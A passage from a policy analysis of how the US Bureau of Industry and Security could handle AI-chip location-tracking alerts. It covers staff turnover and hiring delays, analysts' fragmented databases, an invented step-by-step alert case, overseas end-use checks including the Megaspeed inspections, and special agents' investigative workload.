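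Departures are a larger drain. Former Commerce officials told CBS News that they estimated up to 50 skilled employees had left over 18 months, including experts in semiconductors and export enforcement. Some of these officials were critical of the department's leadership, and Commerce did not respond to CBS's questions about the departures. If the estimate is right, BIS was losing up to about 33 skilled employees a year, or 6 percent of its staff at the end of 2024.

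Turnover in 2025 was reportedly much higher, at 19 percent, which would mean about 100 departures across the whole agency that year. The 6 percent and 19 percent rates could both be true if most of those who left were junior or did work that the former officials would not have called skilled. To stay the same size, enforcement would have to recruit about 17 people a year at 6 percent turnover and about 52 at 19 percent, which is as many positions as it gained between 2024 and 2026.

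Neither rate measures the loss of experience. When a new graduate replaces an engineer who has spent ten years on chip controls, the number of filled positions stays the same, but the new engineer will take longer over each license determination and may be a less convincing witness in court.

Hiring rules slowed replacements in 2025. On January 20, President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring, with exceptions for national security and public safety that could cover export enforcement agents. An executive order in October replaced the freeze with a requirement that a committee of senior officials at each agency approve new hires. BIS could seek an exemption or an approval, but either adds a step before it can advertise a job.

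### The first year of a new position

Even a position that Congress has funded produces little casework in its first year. BIS has to advertise the job, choose a candidate and wait for a background investigation. A new agent then needs training. The basic course for criminal investigators at the Federal Law Enforcement Training Centers, which most federal agencies use, takes about 12 weeks. It does not teach export law, so the agent still has to learn the export regulations and how BIS builds a case.

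The budget documents allow for some of this delay. They count staff both in positions and in "full-time equivalents", where one equivalent is one person's pay for a full year. Someone who starts in April, halfway through the fiscal year, counts as one position but half an equivalent. In its 2026 request, the Bureau of Industry and Security counted 226 new enforcement positions as 176 equivalents. It therefore assumed that the average new position would be filled in less than three months and occupied for a little over nine months of the first year.

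That was optimistic, because the request depended on Congress passing a budget on time. It also counted paid time, which includes the time recruits spend in training.

If the money arrives *m* months into the fiscal year, hiring takes *h* months and training takes *t* months, a new agent has 12 − *m* − *h* − *t* months left for cases that year, or none if the delays total 12 months or more. The table applies this formula to different assumptions. The six-month figures for hiring and training are illustrative, not published by BIS.

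| Assumption | Money arrives after | Hiring | Training | Casework in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget on time, hiring as fast as BIS assumed, basic course only | 0 months | 2.7 months | 3 months | 6.3 months |
| Budget on time, slower hiring and fuller training | 0 months | 6 months | 6 months | none |
| Budget on April 1, hiring as fast as BIS assumed, basic course only | 6 months | 2.7 months | 3 months | about 0.3 months |
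| Budget on April 1, slower hiring and fuller training | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | none |

The scenario in the first row is no longer possible for fiscal year 2027, because two months of the year have passed without the money. If the budget passed in April, even an agent hired as quickly as possible would have only about a week to work on cases before the fiscal year ended.

BIS can shorten the delay by recruiting investigators from other federal agencies, who have already taken the basic course and may have security clearances. This may explain why, according to Mondaq, agents hired in fiscal year 2026 were already working cases before the year ended. But the agencies with the most relevant experience are the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations, and hiring an export investigator from either one doesn't increase the total number of people the government has on these cases.

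Rapid expansion would also take time from the present staff. Fewer than 200 current agents would be available to supervise the 250 recruits arriving in the United States. If experienced agents each gave up a day a week to train recruits, the field offices might complete less casework in the first few months than they do now.

Analysts should be quicker to add than agents because they do not need the criminal investigators' course. They could start reviewing alerts some months before agents hired under the same budget could open cases, so the first effect of a larger budget might be more leads waiting for an agent.

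If Congress passed a full-year budget on April 1, 2027, and hiring and training took six months each, the new agents would begin casework in April 2028. That is four months after the December 2027 deadline the Chip Security Act could set for location reporting.

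## Screening an alert: the analysts and their data tools

Enforcement analysts would see an escalated alert before any agent did. They would check records for an ordinary explanation for the missing chips. On the assumptions used here, this takes about 12 hours of work per alert, most of it spent searching databases that do not connect to each other.

### The analysts and their output

BIS's web page *Office of Enforcement Analysis (OEA)* lists three divisions that share the analysts' work. The Investigative Analysis Division develops leads and helps agents with their cases. The International Operations Division chooses which foreign buyers to visit. The Strategic Intelligence Division gathers intelligence on foreign buyers for the officials who review license applications. A chip alert could concern all three, so BIS would have to decide which one receives it.

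BIS's budget requests do not give the number of analysts, but staffing figures suggest it is at most about 75. Export Enforcement has about 272 people, and just under 200 of them are special agents. The rest include managers, support staff and the office that handles foreign boycotts, as well as analysts. If three quarters of them are analysts, BIS has about 55.

The 2027 budget request could double that number. Mondaq describes the 57 positions for generating leads and prosecuting cases as analyst jobs in the Office of Enforcement Analysis, though some may be for people who prepare cases. Analysts are also fairly cheap. BIS's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* put a new enforcement analyst's salary at $133,692, though benefits, office space and data subscriptions add to the cost.

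BIS publishes incomplete figures on the analysts' output. It reports the number of end-use checks, which rose from 1,509 in fiscal year 2023 to 1,840 in 2025. Analysts choose and rate these checks but do not carry out most of them. BIS also reports warning letters, detained shipments and seizures, but not how many of them began with an analyst's work. It does not publish a yearly count of the leads that analysts send to agents.

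License reviews take up much of the analysts' time. According to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025, about a fifth fewer than in fiscal year 2023. Enforcement staff cannot examine every application in detail, so they use the internal watch list to pick out the ones that need it. The number of applications may rise again now that advanced chips need a license for five more countries.

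When a license application needs an intelligence report on the buyer, Export Enforcement is supposed to finish it within ten days, and in fiscal year 2023 it did so 93 percent of the time. Chip alerts have no such deadline yet. Unless BIS sets one, a busy analyst will probably finish the license report before turning to the alert.

### An invented alert, step by step

Suppose that in 2028 a fictional company, Selat Compute, owns a data center in Johor, Malaysia, with 1,000 tracked chips. Then 64 of the chips, which fill eight servers, stop reporting. Two weeks later they still aren't reporting and Selat has not documented a repair, so the software escalates the alert.

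The analyst first uses the chips' serial numbers to find out who bought them. If Nvidia knows only which manufacturer put the chips into servers, the analyst has to ask that manufacturer for the customer's name. The analyst then looks for Selat's license, or the monthly report that replaces a license if the buyer has an American parent. If the chips arrived before November 2026, there may be neither.

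License files are in a system called CUESS. Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations watched BIS officials use the system's search program in August 2024 and described what they saw in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). The program could search for only one company at a time, and some fields required an exact match. A search for "Selat Compute Sdn Bhd" might therefore miss a license filed under "Selat Compute Sdn. Bhd." To get a complete answer, several analysts would run overlapping searches, export the results to Excel and compare their spreadsheets.

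When goods leave the United States, the exporter usually files a declaration that names the buyer, the goods and the destination. These filings are the analysts' main source on shipments, but they do not cover trade between foreign countries. If a factory in Taiwan assembled Selat's servers and shipped them straight to Malaysia, nobody had to file a US declaration, even though US export rules apply to the servers because manufacturers use American technology to make the chips.

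Even when servers are shipped from the United States, the filing covers only the first shipment. Prosecutors have accused three people of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. A truthful filing for a shipment to one of those companies would name the Southeast Asian buyer but not record what the buyer did next.

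Filings can also be false. One defendant convicted in fiscal year 2025 had submitted false export documents in a scheme to smuggle stolen vehicles. BIS calculated that 98 percent of the filings in fiscal year 2023 complied with its regulations, but that figure leaves out undeclared goods.

To fill the gap, the analyst can check the license file, ask the server manufacturer for delivery records, or use foreign trade data that BIS buys. Trade data may show that Malaysia imported more servers from Taiwan that month, but not which company received them. The manufacturer's records are more useful because they can match serial numbers to a delivery address.

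**Ownership.** The analyst now checks whether Selat has a Chinese parent. Commercial databases collect company registrations from many countries and link them through shared owners, directors and addresses. The databases can be out of date, and they cannot identify an owner who registers a company in someone else's name. In this example, Selat belongs to a Singapore holding company owned by two people in Hong Kong. The analyst has to find out whether they own it for themselves or on behalf of a Chinese company.

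Some of the evidence will be in Chinese. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a former BIS official told House Foreign Affairs Committee staff that the bureau had only one employee proficient in Mandarin during the official's time there. AI translation has since made this less of an obstacle, but someone who knows Chinese business practice will still notice things in a company's records that a translation does not explain.

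**Past checks and intelligence.** The analyst looks for Selat and its owners on the watch list and in the files of earlier investigations. Those files are in a separate system, IMS-R. In 2024, IMS-R could not search the text of documents, so staff had to open and read each file. A name search would have missed an owner of Selat who was mentioned only in an interview report.

Intelligence is kept apart from both systems. BIS writes "Bona Fides Information Reports", which assess the risk of dealing with a particular foreign company, and stores them on a classified SharePoint site. GAO found that the information relevant to a license application was spread over four channels:

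| Channel | What it holds or carries | Classified? |
|---|---|---|
| CUESS | License applications that BIS is processing | No |
| USXPORTS, run by the Defense Department | Applications sent to other departments, and their recommendations | Yes |
| BIS SharePoint site | Reports on foreign companies and other documents, from 2016 onward | Yes |
| Classified email | Information for meetings about disputed applications | Yes |

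GAO examined problems at the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, whose staff had limited access to the SharePoint site. Energy Department officials did not always know that a report on a company existed. BIS analysts should have less trouble, since their own office supplies this intelligence, but they still have to repeat each search in classified systems and cannot freely copy what they find there into an unclassified file.

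The analyst finds nothing in the records to explain why the servers are silent, and so writes to Selat and the manufacturer. Selat replies that it sent all eight servers back to Taiwan for repair. The manufacturer has a record of receiving only six, which leaves two servers, with 16 chips, unaccounted for.

Two servers are missing and there is no clear sign of a crime, so the analyst's sensible choice is to ask for an end-use check. The analyst could have closed the alert if the manufacturer had received all eight servers, or sent a lead straight to an agent if the records had shown a Chinese parent and no license.

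BIS does not publish how long these tasks take, so the hours in the table are assumptions. The hours in the right-hand column apply if software searches most of the sources together and recognizes different spellings of a name.

| Step | Hours with separate searches | Hours with combined search |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the buyer and find the license | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Search shipping records | 2 | 1 |
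| Trace the owners | 3 | 1.5 |
| Look for past checks and intelligence | 2 | 0.5 |
| Request and read the companies' records | 1 | 1 |
| Compare the evidence, write it up and decide | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

The table leaves out waiting time. If Selat and the manufacturer take three weeks to reply, the alert stays open for at least three weeks, no matter how fast the software is.

The 810 escalated alerts a year in the earlier example (760 false alarms and 50 real cases) would take 9,720 hours at 12 hours each. If each analyst has 1,600 hours a year after leave and training, BIS would need about six analysts. Three times as many alerts would require about 18, or a third of the estimated 55. BIS could probably spare six by delaying other work, but assigning 18 would seriously cut into license reviews and the selection of end-use checks.

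### What BIS has asked for and bought

The best-known account of the agency's software is a 2022 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. It found that analysts worked mostly with Google searches and an old version of Excel. BIS staff estimated that they spent about 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it. BIS has since bought new tools.

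BIS had trouble getting money to replace the old systems. For fiscal year 2024, BIS (2023) requested $3.0 million for enforcement and $2.8 million for the licensing arm to organize its data and analyze it better. The money was meant to help the bureau move on from "Y2K-era standards and technologies". Congress did not increase the bureau's budget that year.

For fiscal year 2025, BIS asked for $3.5 million to begin replacing IMS-R and SNAP-R, the system companies use to apply for licenses. IMS-R dates from 2008 and SNAP-R from 2006. License applications had risen from 14,966 in 2006 to 38,398 in 2023, and BIS described the two systems as "buckling" under the work. The $3.5 million would have paid for a design team and a common data structure, with the replacements to follow in later years.

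The same request would have cut contracts for information technology and telecommunications by about $5.3 million, more than the modernization project would have cost. Congress did not increase the budget that year either. The request for fiscal year 2026 contained no separate increase for new software.

These sums were small compared with what BIS thought it needed. Officials told the Senate investigators in 2024 that modernization would cost $100 million, either at once or as $25 million a year for four years. The investigators concluded that all the problems found in 2022 still existed. But they watched the demonstration in August 2024, two months before BIS awarded its largest contract for analysis software, so their findings do not show how well analysts can search today.

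The contract went to Palantir, a company that builds data platforms for governments and businesses. *BIS Supply Chain Intelligence Vendor Analysis*, a tally of federal contract records by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), shows that BIS had committed $4.6 million of the contract's $9.5 million maximum by January 2026. The table lists the five largest suppliers in the tally.

| Supplier | What BIS bought | Money committed by January 2026 |
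|---|---|---|
| Dun & Bradstreet | Company records | $7.1 million since 2021 |
| Palantir | A platform for combining and analyzing data | $4.6 million since October 2024 |
| Sayari | Data on company ownership | $1.7 million since 2021 |
| S&P Global | Trade data | $0.8 million since 2018 |
| Bloomberg | Supply-chain data and terminals | $0.4 million since 2023 |

Most of this money paid for data. Palantir's platform is meant to make the data easier to use. One of its functions, entity resolution, recognizes when differently written names refer to the same company, so "Sdn. Bhd." and "Sdn Bhd" would no longer produce different results. Another is a knowledge graph, a map of the links between companies, owners and addresses. An analyst who opened Selat's entry could see that one of its owners also owned part of a company on the watch list.

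A platform like this can copy records from old systems and search them together, so BIS could get some of the benefit without replacing CUESS or IMS-R. The contract records do not show which BIS files the platform contains, or whether it runs on a classified network. If it holds only commercial data, it will help analysts trace Selat's owners but will not help them find an old interview report.

BIS spent little on specialized data on China. It paid $20,000 a year for Kharon, a service that researches the risks of dealing with Chinese companies, and $25,000 for a one-day trial of WireScreen, which has profiles of more than 14 million of them. The larger databases also cover China.

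Some of these tools may no longer be available. According to the tally, Sayari's contract period ends in March 2026 and Palantir's in October 2026. Unless BIS has renewed or replaced them, analysts could have fewer tools for the first tracking alerts than they had in 2025.

BIS has said less about AI. Peters (2026) told Congress in February that the bureau would prioritize hiring and "advanced analytics", but he did not name a product. Current language models could do much of the reading in the Selat example. They could translate the owners' company filings, compare the two sets of repair records and draft the summary. To use one on intelligence reports, BIS would need a model approved for classified material.

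BIS would also need to measure how many of the real cases such a model catches. Overall accuracy would be misleading because only 50 of the 810 alerts in the example are real, so a program that closed every alert would be correct 94 percent of the time and would miss all the smuggling. To check for missed cases, BIS could have analysts review a random sample of the alerts that the model recommends closing.

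### How much software could help

Faster search software could greatly raise analysts' output because they spend so much of their time searching. If searching takes a share *s* of their time and the software makes it *k* times faster, their output rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*). With the 2022 estimate of 80 percent for *s*, doubling the speed of searches would raise output by 67 percent. Even instant searches could raise it only fivefold, because the analysis would take as long as before. In the Selat example, combined search cuts the work from 12 hours to 7, which raises output by 71 percent.

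A much smaller productivity gain would cover the platform's cost. The $4.6 million committed to Palantir would pay for about 11 enforcement positions for a year at the 2026 average cost per position. If 55 analysts use the platform, making them 20 percent more productive for one year would match adding 11 analysts.

A former senior BIS agent quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) said better data analytics would help the agency "identify violations more easily". He also thought BIS could use more analysts in Washington. Peters likewise expected the new staff and tools to produce more investigative leads.

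But agents already have leads they cannot pursue. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported in its 2026 request that each agent had an average of 19 leads in addition to open cases. If software doubled the number of leads but the bureau had no more agents, most of the additional leads would wait. Some would become useless, because a smuggler can move or resell a server within days.

Software that searches millions of shipping records for suspicious patterns can add to the agents' backlog by creating new leads, while software that helps analysts resolve existing alerts can reduce the number that go any further. If analysts passed on all 50 real cases for a visit or an investigation, along with 10 percent of the 760 false alarms, officers and agents would receive 126 alerts, of which 40 percent were real. If better records let analysts close all but 2 percent of the false alarms, officers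 and agents would receive 65 alerts, of which 77 percent were real, and would catch the same smuggling with about half the work.

More leads can also be useful when agents cannot take them all, as long as someone ranks them. An agent with time for two new cases will choose better from 40 well-documented leads than from 20 poor ones. The analyst can make the choice easier by attaching the ownership chart and shipping records to each lead. In 2024 this took extra work because IMS-R did not accept Excel files, so staff had to convert them before uploading.

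Analysts can act on some leads without an agent. They can put a company on the watch list, advise against its next license application or propose it for the Entity List. In fiscal year 2023, nominations from Export Enforcement led to more than 465 additions to the Entity List. If Selat could not explain its two missing servers, BIS could refuse it more chips without proving a crime. That would not recover the 16 chips, and the owners might start again under another name, but BIS could do it in much less time than the four or five years a case usually takes.

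For chip alerts, BIS would therefore gain most at first from software that gathers the records on a known buyer. Software that looks for new suspects will be more useful once BIS has the agents to investigate them. The 2027 request would add 290 agents and at most 57 analysts, so if Congress funded it in full, BIS could eventually use many more leads than it can now.

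## Checking a site abroad: export control officers and end-use checks

In the Selat example, the analyst has searched the records and two servers are still missing, so someone has to go to Johor and look for them. In mid-2025 BIS had 12 officers abroad for work like this. It now counts 25 and has asked Congress for 65.

### Choosing a site

Most end-use checks start with a shipment that looks risky to an analyst. BIS issues guidance each year on which goods, buyers and destinations deserve priority, but analysts apply it unevenly. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General interviewed eight analysts who chose checks on exports that might reach Russia or Belarus. Most did not say whether they used the guidance, and one was not familiar with it. One analyst looked at shipments from 12 months earlier, while another went back as far as five years. None had assessed the risks in the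 region they covered.

Chip alerts would make it easier to choose what to check, because each one identifies a site and often particular servers. BIS would still have to decide whether Selat matters more than a suspicious machine-tool dealer in Istanbul. The auditors recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that a fixed number would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets yearly targets for checks, and one published goal, in *Protect U.S. Critical and Emerging Technology*, was to increase the number of checks by September 2025.

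After a supervisor approves a check, the analyst tries to get the license and its conditions, the invoice, the shipping documents and, if possible, photographs of the goods. For a data center, the most useful document would be the manufacturer's list of serial numbers.

### Getting in

An export control officer has no police powers abroad and cannot enter a building unless the company or the host government cooperates. Some governments have delayed visits for months. In October 2022 BIS gave governments 60 days to let it carry out a check, as Axelrod (2023), then the head of Export Enforcement, told Congress. If a government misses that deadline, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it can move toward adding the company to the Entity List. BIS has also penalized companies for evading checks. This was the reason for some of the 26 Entity List additions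 it announced in October 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily.

The policy gives governments a reason to cooperate, because their companies lose access to American goods if they don't. But if a government used the full 120 days, a smuggler would have that long to move a server.

BIS has officers in Beijing and Hong Kong, and it arranges visits in mainland China through the country's commerce ministry. These officers would be of limited use for chip alerts, because the ministry would have little reason to help BIS find a smuggled chip that signaled from a Chinese data center. BIS would learn more by visiting the chip's last lawful owner, who is probably in another country.

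BIS has a post in Singapore, and Singaporean police took part in the June 2025 check at Megaspeed, but the police enforce Singapore's own laws. They investigated whether the company's former chief executive had made false declarations about server purchases, and found insufficient evidence. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025*. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

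BIS had no officer in Malaysia in mid-2025, though an official visited a Megaspeed site there in 2024. The Malaysian government has taken on some of the work itself. Its trade minister said Washington had asked it to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and he formed a task force on data centers with the digital minister, Fortune (2025) reported. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* explains that the country now also requires permits for trade in those chips. In June 2026 its customs officers stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. If the servers had left, a later end-use check could have established only that they were gone. The shipper had declared them as computer parts and was about to send them abroad again, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

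**The Gulf.** BIS has a post in Dubai, and the United States has agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia that attach security conditions to chip sales. Private firms may do some of the checking. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal is the Commerce-approved outside security consultant for a group of AI chips at KAUST, a Saudi research university. The firm disclosed this role in *Verifying The Stack* (2026), its paper on how to verify exported AI systems. A consultant at the site could count servers far more often than a BIS officer, but BIS would need a way to test the consultant's work.

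### What a visit to a data center can establish

Selat's 1,000 chips fill 125 servers. An officer with the manufacturer's list can count the servers and compare their serial numbers. If each server takes two minutes, the check takes a little over four hours. A site with 5,000 chips would take about 21 hours, or nearly three working days.

Checking a sample is faster but reliably detects only large losses. Suppose *m* of a site's *N* servers are missing, and the officer picks *n* serial numbers at random from the list and asks to see those servers. The probability that the sample includes at least one missing server is 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If smugglers had taken 25 of Selat's 125 servers, a sample of 20 would have a more than 99 percent chance of including a missing one. If only two were missing, the chance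 would be about 30 percent. In this case the officer does not need a random sample, because the repair records show which two servers to ask for.

A serial number identifies a machine and its maker, but investigators need the maker's cooperation to find the buyer. In November, Bloomberg reporters found the serial number of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips in loan documents from a Shanghai data center. A public warranty database showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company, had made the rack. Gigabyte would not tell the reporters who bought it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. BIS has more leverage than reporters over suppliers that depend on American chips, but it may have to ask several resellers in turn.

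Labels can also be false. Liberal.gr's *Nvidia* cites an unnamed person close to the server maker Supermicro as saying that smugglers have copied serial numbers onto other servers when they expected an inspection. An officer can ask the operator to switch on the servers and display the identifier stored in each chip, which is harder to fake than a sticker. This takes longer and is impractical for servers still in their boxes.

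The officer can count the servers, but finding out who rents them requires customer contracts and usage records, and perhaps an engineer to interpret them.

Because BIS normally announces its visits, Selat could borrow two similar servers for the day or bring the missing ones back. Even if Selat did neither, the count would be valid only for that day. With location tracking, an analyst would have good reason to reopen the alert if two servers started reporting the day before the officer arrived and stopped the day after.

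### The inspections at Megaspeed

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia because the size of the company's purchases had raised suspicion. American officials were concerned that Nvidia equipment there was still in its original boxes, since the company could have shipped it elsewhere after the inspection. They also suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. Three people familiar with the inspections gave these details to The New York Times, as summarized in the Arabic article *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*.

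Boxed chips would also be a problem for tracking, since a chip without power can't report its location. Unless the system treated unopened chips separately, it would either raise an alert for every delivery to a warehouse or fail to track the chips until someone plugged them in.

The second known visit by US agents was the June 2025 check with Singaporean police. Neither Commerce nor the Justice Department has published what the agents found. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list that month. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) points out that the departments' joint statement does not explain why.

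Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites too and reported no evidence of diversion, but the published figures do not account for all the chips. Customs records from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, more than half of them Blackwells, according to Crypto News Navigator. Nvidia's teams saw only a few thousand Blackwells in the data centers. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the warehouse stock matched the remaining imports.

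Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says American, Malaysian and Nvidia inspectors found no illicit transfers. The inspectors could have found none even if chips are missing, because an inspector who has not counted every chip may not notice a shortfall. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. If the law firm publishes serial numbers and locations, BIS could check the results with a few visits.

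On November 23, 2026, Commerce moved to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, 26 months after the first visit and 17 months after the second. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several other departments had agreed for months that the company belonged on the list, "but Commerce has the pen", according to Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026). If he is right, more officers would not have shortened that part of the delay.

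### Ratings and follow-up

If Selat produces the two missing servers, the check gets a favorable rating. If it can't, the officer could recommend "unfavorable", but "unverified" also covers goods the officer cannot trace. An "unverified" rating does not require an investigative lead, so unless BIS changes this for chips, an analyst could give Selat that rating, add it to the watch list and never send the matter to an agent.

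The inspector general's auditors looked at 676 checks connected with Russia and Belarus from fiscal years 2022 and 2023:

| Rating | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | 544 | 80 percent |
| Unverified | 94 | 14 percent |
| Unfavorable | 38 | 6 percent |

Twenty percent of the end-use checks were not favorable, mostly because officers could not complete them. BIS cited that figure as proof that its checks work, and some did find problems. BIS would also need to visit some randomly chosen buyers to know whether its analysts pick buyers better than chance.

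BIS followed up poorly on the 94 unverified checks. Analysts put only 26 of the companies on the watch list promptly and left 15 off it altogether. They added one company 706 days after its check closed, though BIS told the auditors this should take days. Only 8 of the 94 checks led to a place on the public Unverified List. One company had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to be. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it. BIS blamed staff turnover and the workload from the Russia sanctions.

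The case system also lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit for 111 of the 157 checks that the auditors examined closely. Analysts later supplied documents for 79 of them, but for seven they could find no documents, not even the officer's report. Missing records would matter for data centers, because an officer making a second visit needs the serial numbers from the first.

These checks date from an unusually busy period, so BIS may handle them better now. A 2020 audit, however, had already found inconsistent selection and late data entry. BIS promised written procedures, but the guides it produced covered only how to enter data.

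Another weakness is that staff of the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that promotes American exports, carry out some checks for BIS. In a review of firearms exports, GAO found that neither agency had guidance on separating these potentially conflicting duties. The same conflict could arise with chips if an official who helps American companies find customers in a country also has to inspect those customers.

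### Officers and checks

BIS does more checks than it did a decade ago, though the number has not risen every year. The table combines figures from GAO, the inspector general and BIS documents. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| Fiscal year | End-use checks | Countries | Staff abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1,033 | – | – |
| 2022 | about 1,479 (inferred) | – | 12 |
| 2023 | 1,509 | – | 12 |
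| 2024 | over 1,440 | 60 | – |
| 2025 | 1,840 | 73 | 12 |
| 2026 | – | – | 25 |

The 2022 figure is the auditors' two-year total of 2,988 minus GAO's count for 2023. The 2024 figure comes from the 2026 budget request, which dates it only as "the last fiscal year"; the year itself comes from a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives.

In 2022 and 2023, the staff abroad consisted of 11 officers and one analyst. In mid-2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed 12 officers in Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. That total probably still includes the analyst, whom Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg place in Canada. With 12 people in ten cities, no post could have had more than three.

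BIS asked for 18 more export control officers in its 2026 request. Kessler counts 25 officers in total, which would mean BIS got 13 of the 18, a much larger share than it got of the enforcement positions it requested overall. Some of the 25 may not be at work yet, and the increase to 65 depends on the 2027 budget.

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, officers abroad carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks, or roughly 1,620. That averages 135 for each of the 12 officers, or about three a week. Others made the remaining 220, including special agents who travel from the United States under the Sentinel program to countries that no officer covers. The average uses 12 officers rather than today's 25 officials because most of the 13 new ones were not there in 2025.

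Even 135 is a poor measure of how many data centers an officer could inspect. BIS conducts checks on individual export transactions, so one trip may account for several checks. The officers also work with foreign governments and companies on matters unrelated to checks. Between 2024 and 2025, the total number of checks rose by more than a quarter with about the same staff abroad. Travelling agents may have done more of them, or the average check may have become quicker.

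The annual report does not break down the 1,840 checks by country, but older figures give a partial picture. Checks connected with Russia and Belarus made up a third of the 2023 total, though many of the buyers were in other countries that goods might pass through. The inspector general's separate audit of China and Hong Kong covered 642 checks over five years. If those were all the checks there, BIS made at most about 130 a year. According to Mondaq, a recent law will give two congressional committees yearly data on some checks in countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, but only for companies on certain restricted lists.

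### The share that chip alerts could take

BIS can redirect its checks quickly, as it did when it raised the number connected with Russia and Belarus from 174 in fiscal year 2022 (12 percent of the total) to 502 in 2023 (33 percent). A third of all checks is therefore a reasonable upper limit for chip alerts if they became the agency's main concern. In an ordinary year, 5 to 10 percent seems more plausible, because officers also have to check aircraft parts, machine tools and everything else that BIS controls.

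The number of visits BIS can make depends on how long each one takes. The table assumes that BIS has the capacity for 1,840 checks of average length a year, as in 2025.

| Share of checking time for chip alerts | Visits if each takes as long as an average check | Visits if each takes twice as long | Visits if each takes three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 92 | 46 | 31 |
| 10 percent | 184 | 92 | 61 |
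| One third | 613 | 307 | 204 |

It is reasonable to guess that a visit to a site like Selat would take twice as long, because a full count takes most of a day and the officer may have to travel from Singapore. At that rate, BIS could visit 46 to 92 sites a year without a major change in priorities.

The location of the visits could lower these numbers. If two thirds of the 92 visits were in Southeast Asia, they would take as much time as about 120 average checks, nearly a year's work for one officer. In mid-2025 BIS had one to three officers in Singapore and none in Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand, which are among the countries where it began requiring chip licenses in November. BIS would have to send new officers to the region or use more travelling agents.

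In the earlier example, analysts forwarded 126 alerts a year, or 65 if they had better records. Some of these would go straight to an agent. If every alert needed a visit, 10 percent of the checking time would cover all 65, or about three quarters of the 126.

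## Opening an investigation: special agents and their caseloads

The officer in Johor asks to see the two missing servers, and Selat's manager cannot produce them. If the analyst writes this up as an investigative lead, it goes to a special agent who probably already has about 20 open cases. BIS had about 150 agents in 2025 and now has just under 200.

### From a lead to a referral

Suppose a broker in California arranged Selat's purchase. The lead would go to the field office that covers his address, where a supervisor would decide whether to open a case. An agent would also ask whether the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations was already investigating the same people. The broker is important because American agents can search his office and arrest him. They can't do either in Hong Kong, where Selat's owners live.

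Agents usually start with records, since the broker would learn from an interview that he is a suspect. Exporters must keep their export records for five years, and many hand them over on request. If the broker might destroy his records, the agent can serve a subpoena, a legal order to produce documents, on his bank and shipping company. BIS can issue subpoenas itself, and in a criminal investigation a prosecutor can obtain them through a grand jury.

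To read the broker's emails or search his phone, the agent normally needs a warrant. A judge will grant one only if the agent shows that the search will probably turn up evidence of a crime, so the agent needs at least a preliminary license determination first. After a search, a forensic specialist copies the devices and the agent reviews the copies. Many of the messages in a chip case may be in Chinese, so someone has to check the translations that prosecutors will show a jury.

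The agent then interviews the broker's employees, the freight company and finally the broker. If the evidence shows that the broker knew he was breaking the law, the agent refers the case to federal prosecutors, who must prove that he acted willfully. Commerce Department lawyers can seek a civil penalty without proving intent.

The criminal and civil cases can also run at the same time. Cadence Design Systems, which supplied chip-design software to a Chinese military university, settled with Commerce in July 2025 and was sentenced in the criminal case in August. In 2024 BIS hired its first chief of corporate enforcement to coordinate its agents and lawyers with prosecutors in cases like this, according to *Export Enforcement*, its review of that year's work.

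Cases that begin with a company's own disclosure should take less of an agent's time, because the company's lawyers collect most of the records. BIS encouraged such disclosures in fiscal year 2023 by warning companies that it would count deliberate concealment of a significant violation against them. It also began giving credit to companies that report violations by others, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*. A server maker that suspected Selat's broker would therefore have a reason to tell BIS.

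BIS does not publish how many hours an investigation takes. The figures below are assumptions for a fairly simple case with one American suspect.

| Step | Agent's hours |
|---|---|
| Review the lead and open the case | 20 |
| Obtain and read business and bank records | 60 |
| Request the license determination and supply the facts for it | 10 |
| Prepare warrants and carry out searches | 50 |
| Search devices and messages | 80 |
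| Interview witnesses and the suspect | 30 |
| Write up the evidence and work with lawyers | 50 |
| Total | 300 |

Three hundred hours is about seven and a half weeks of full-time work. The case would last much longer than that, because the agent has to wait for banks, engineers, judges and foreign governments. A trial would add to the total.

### Where the agents work

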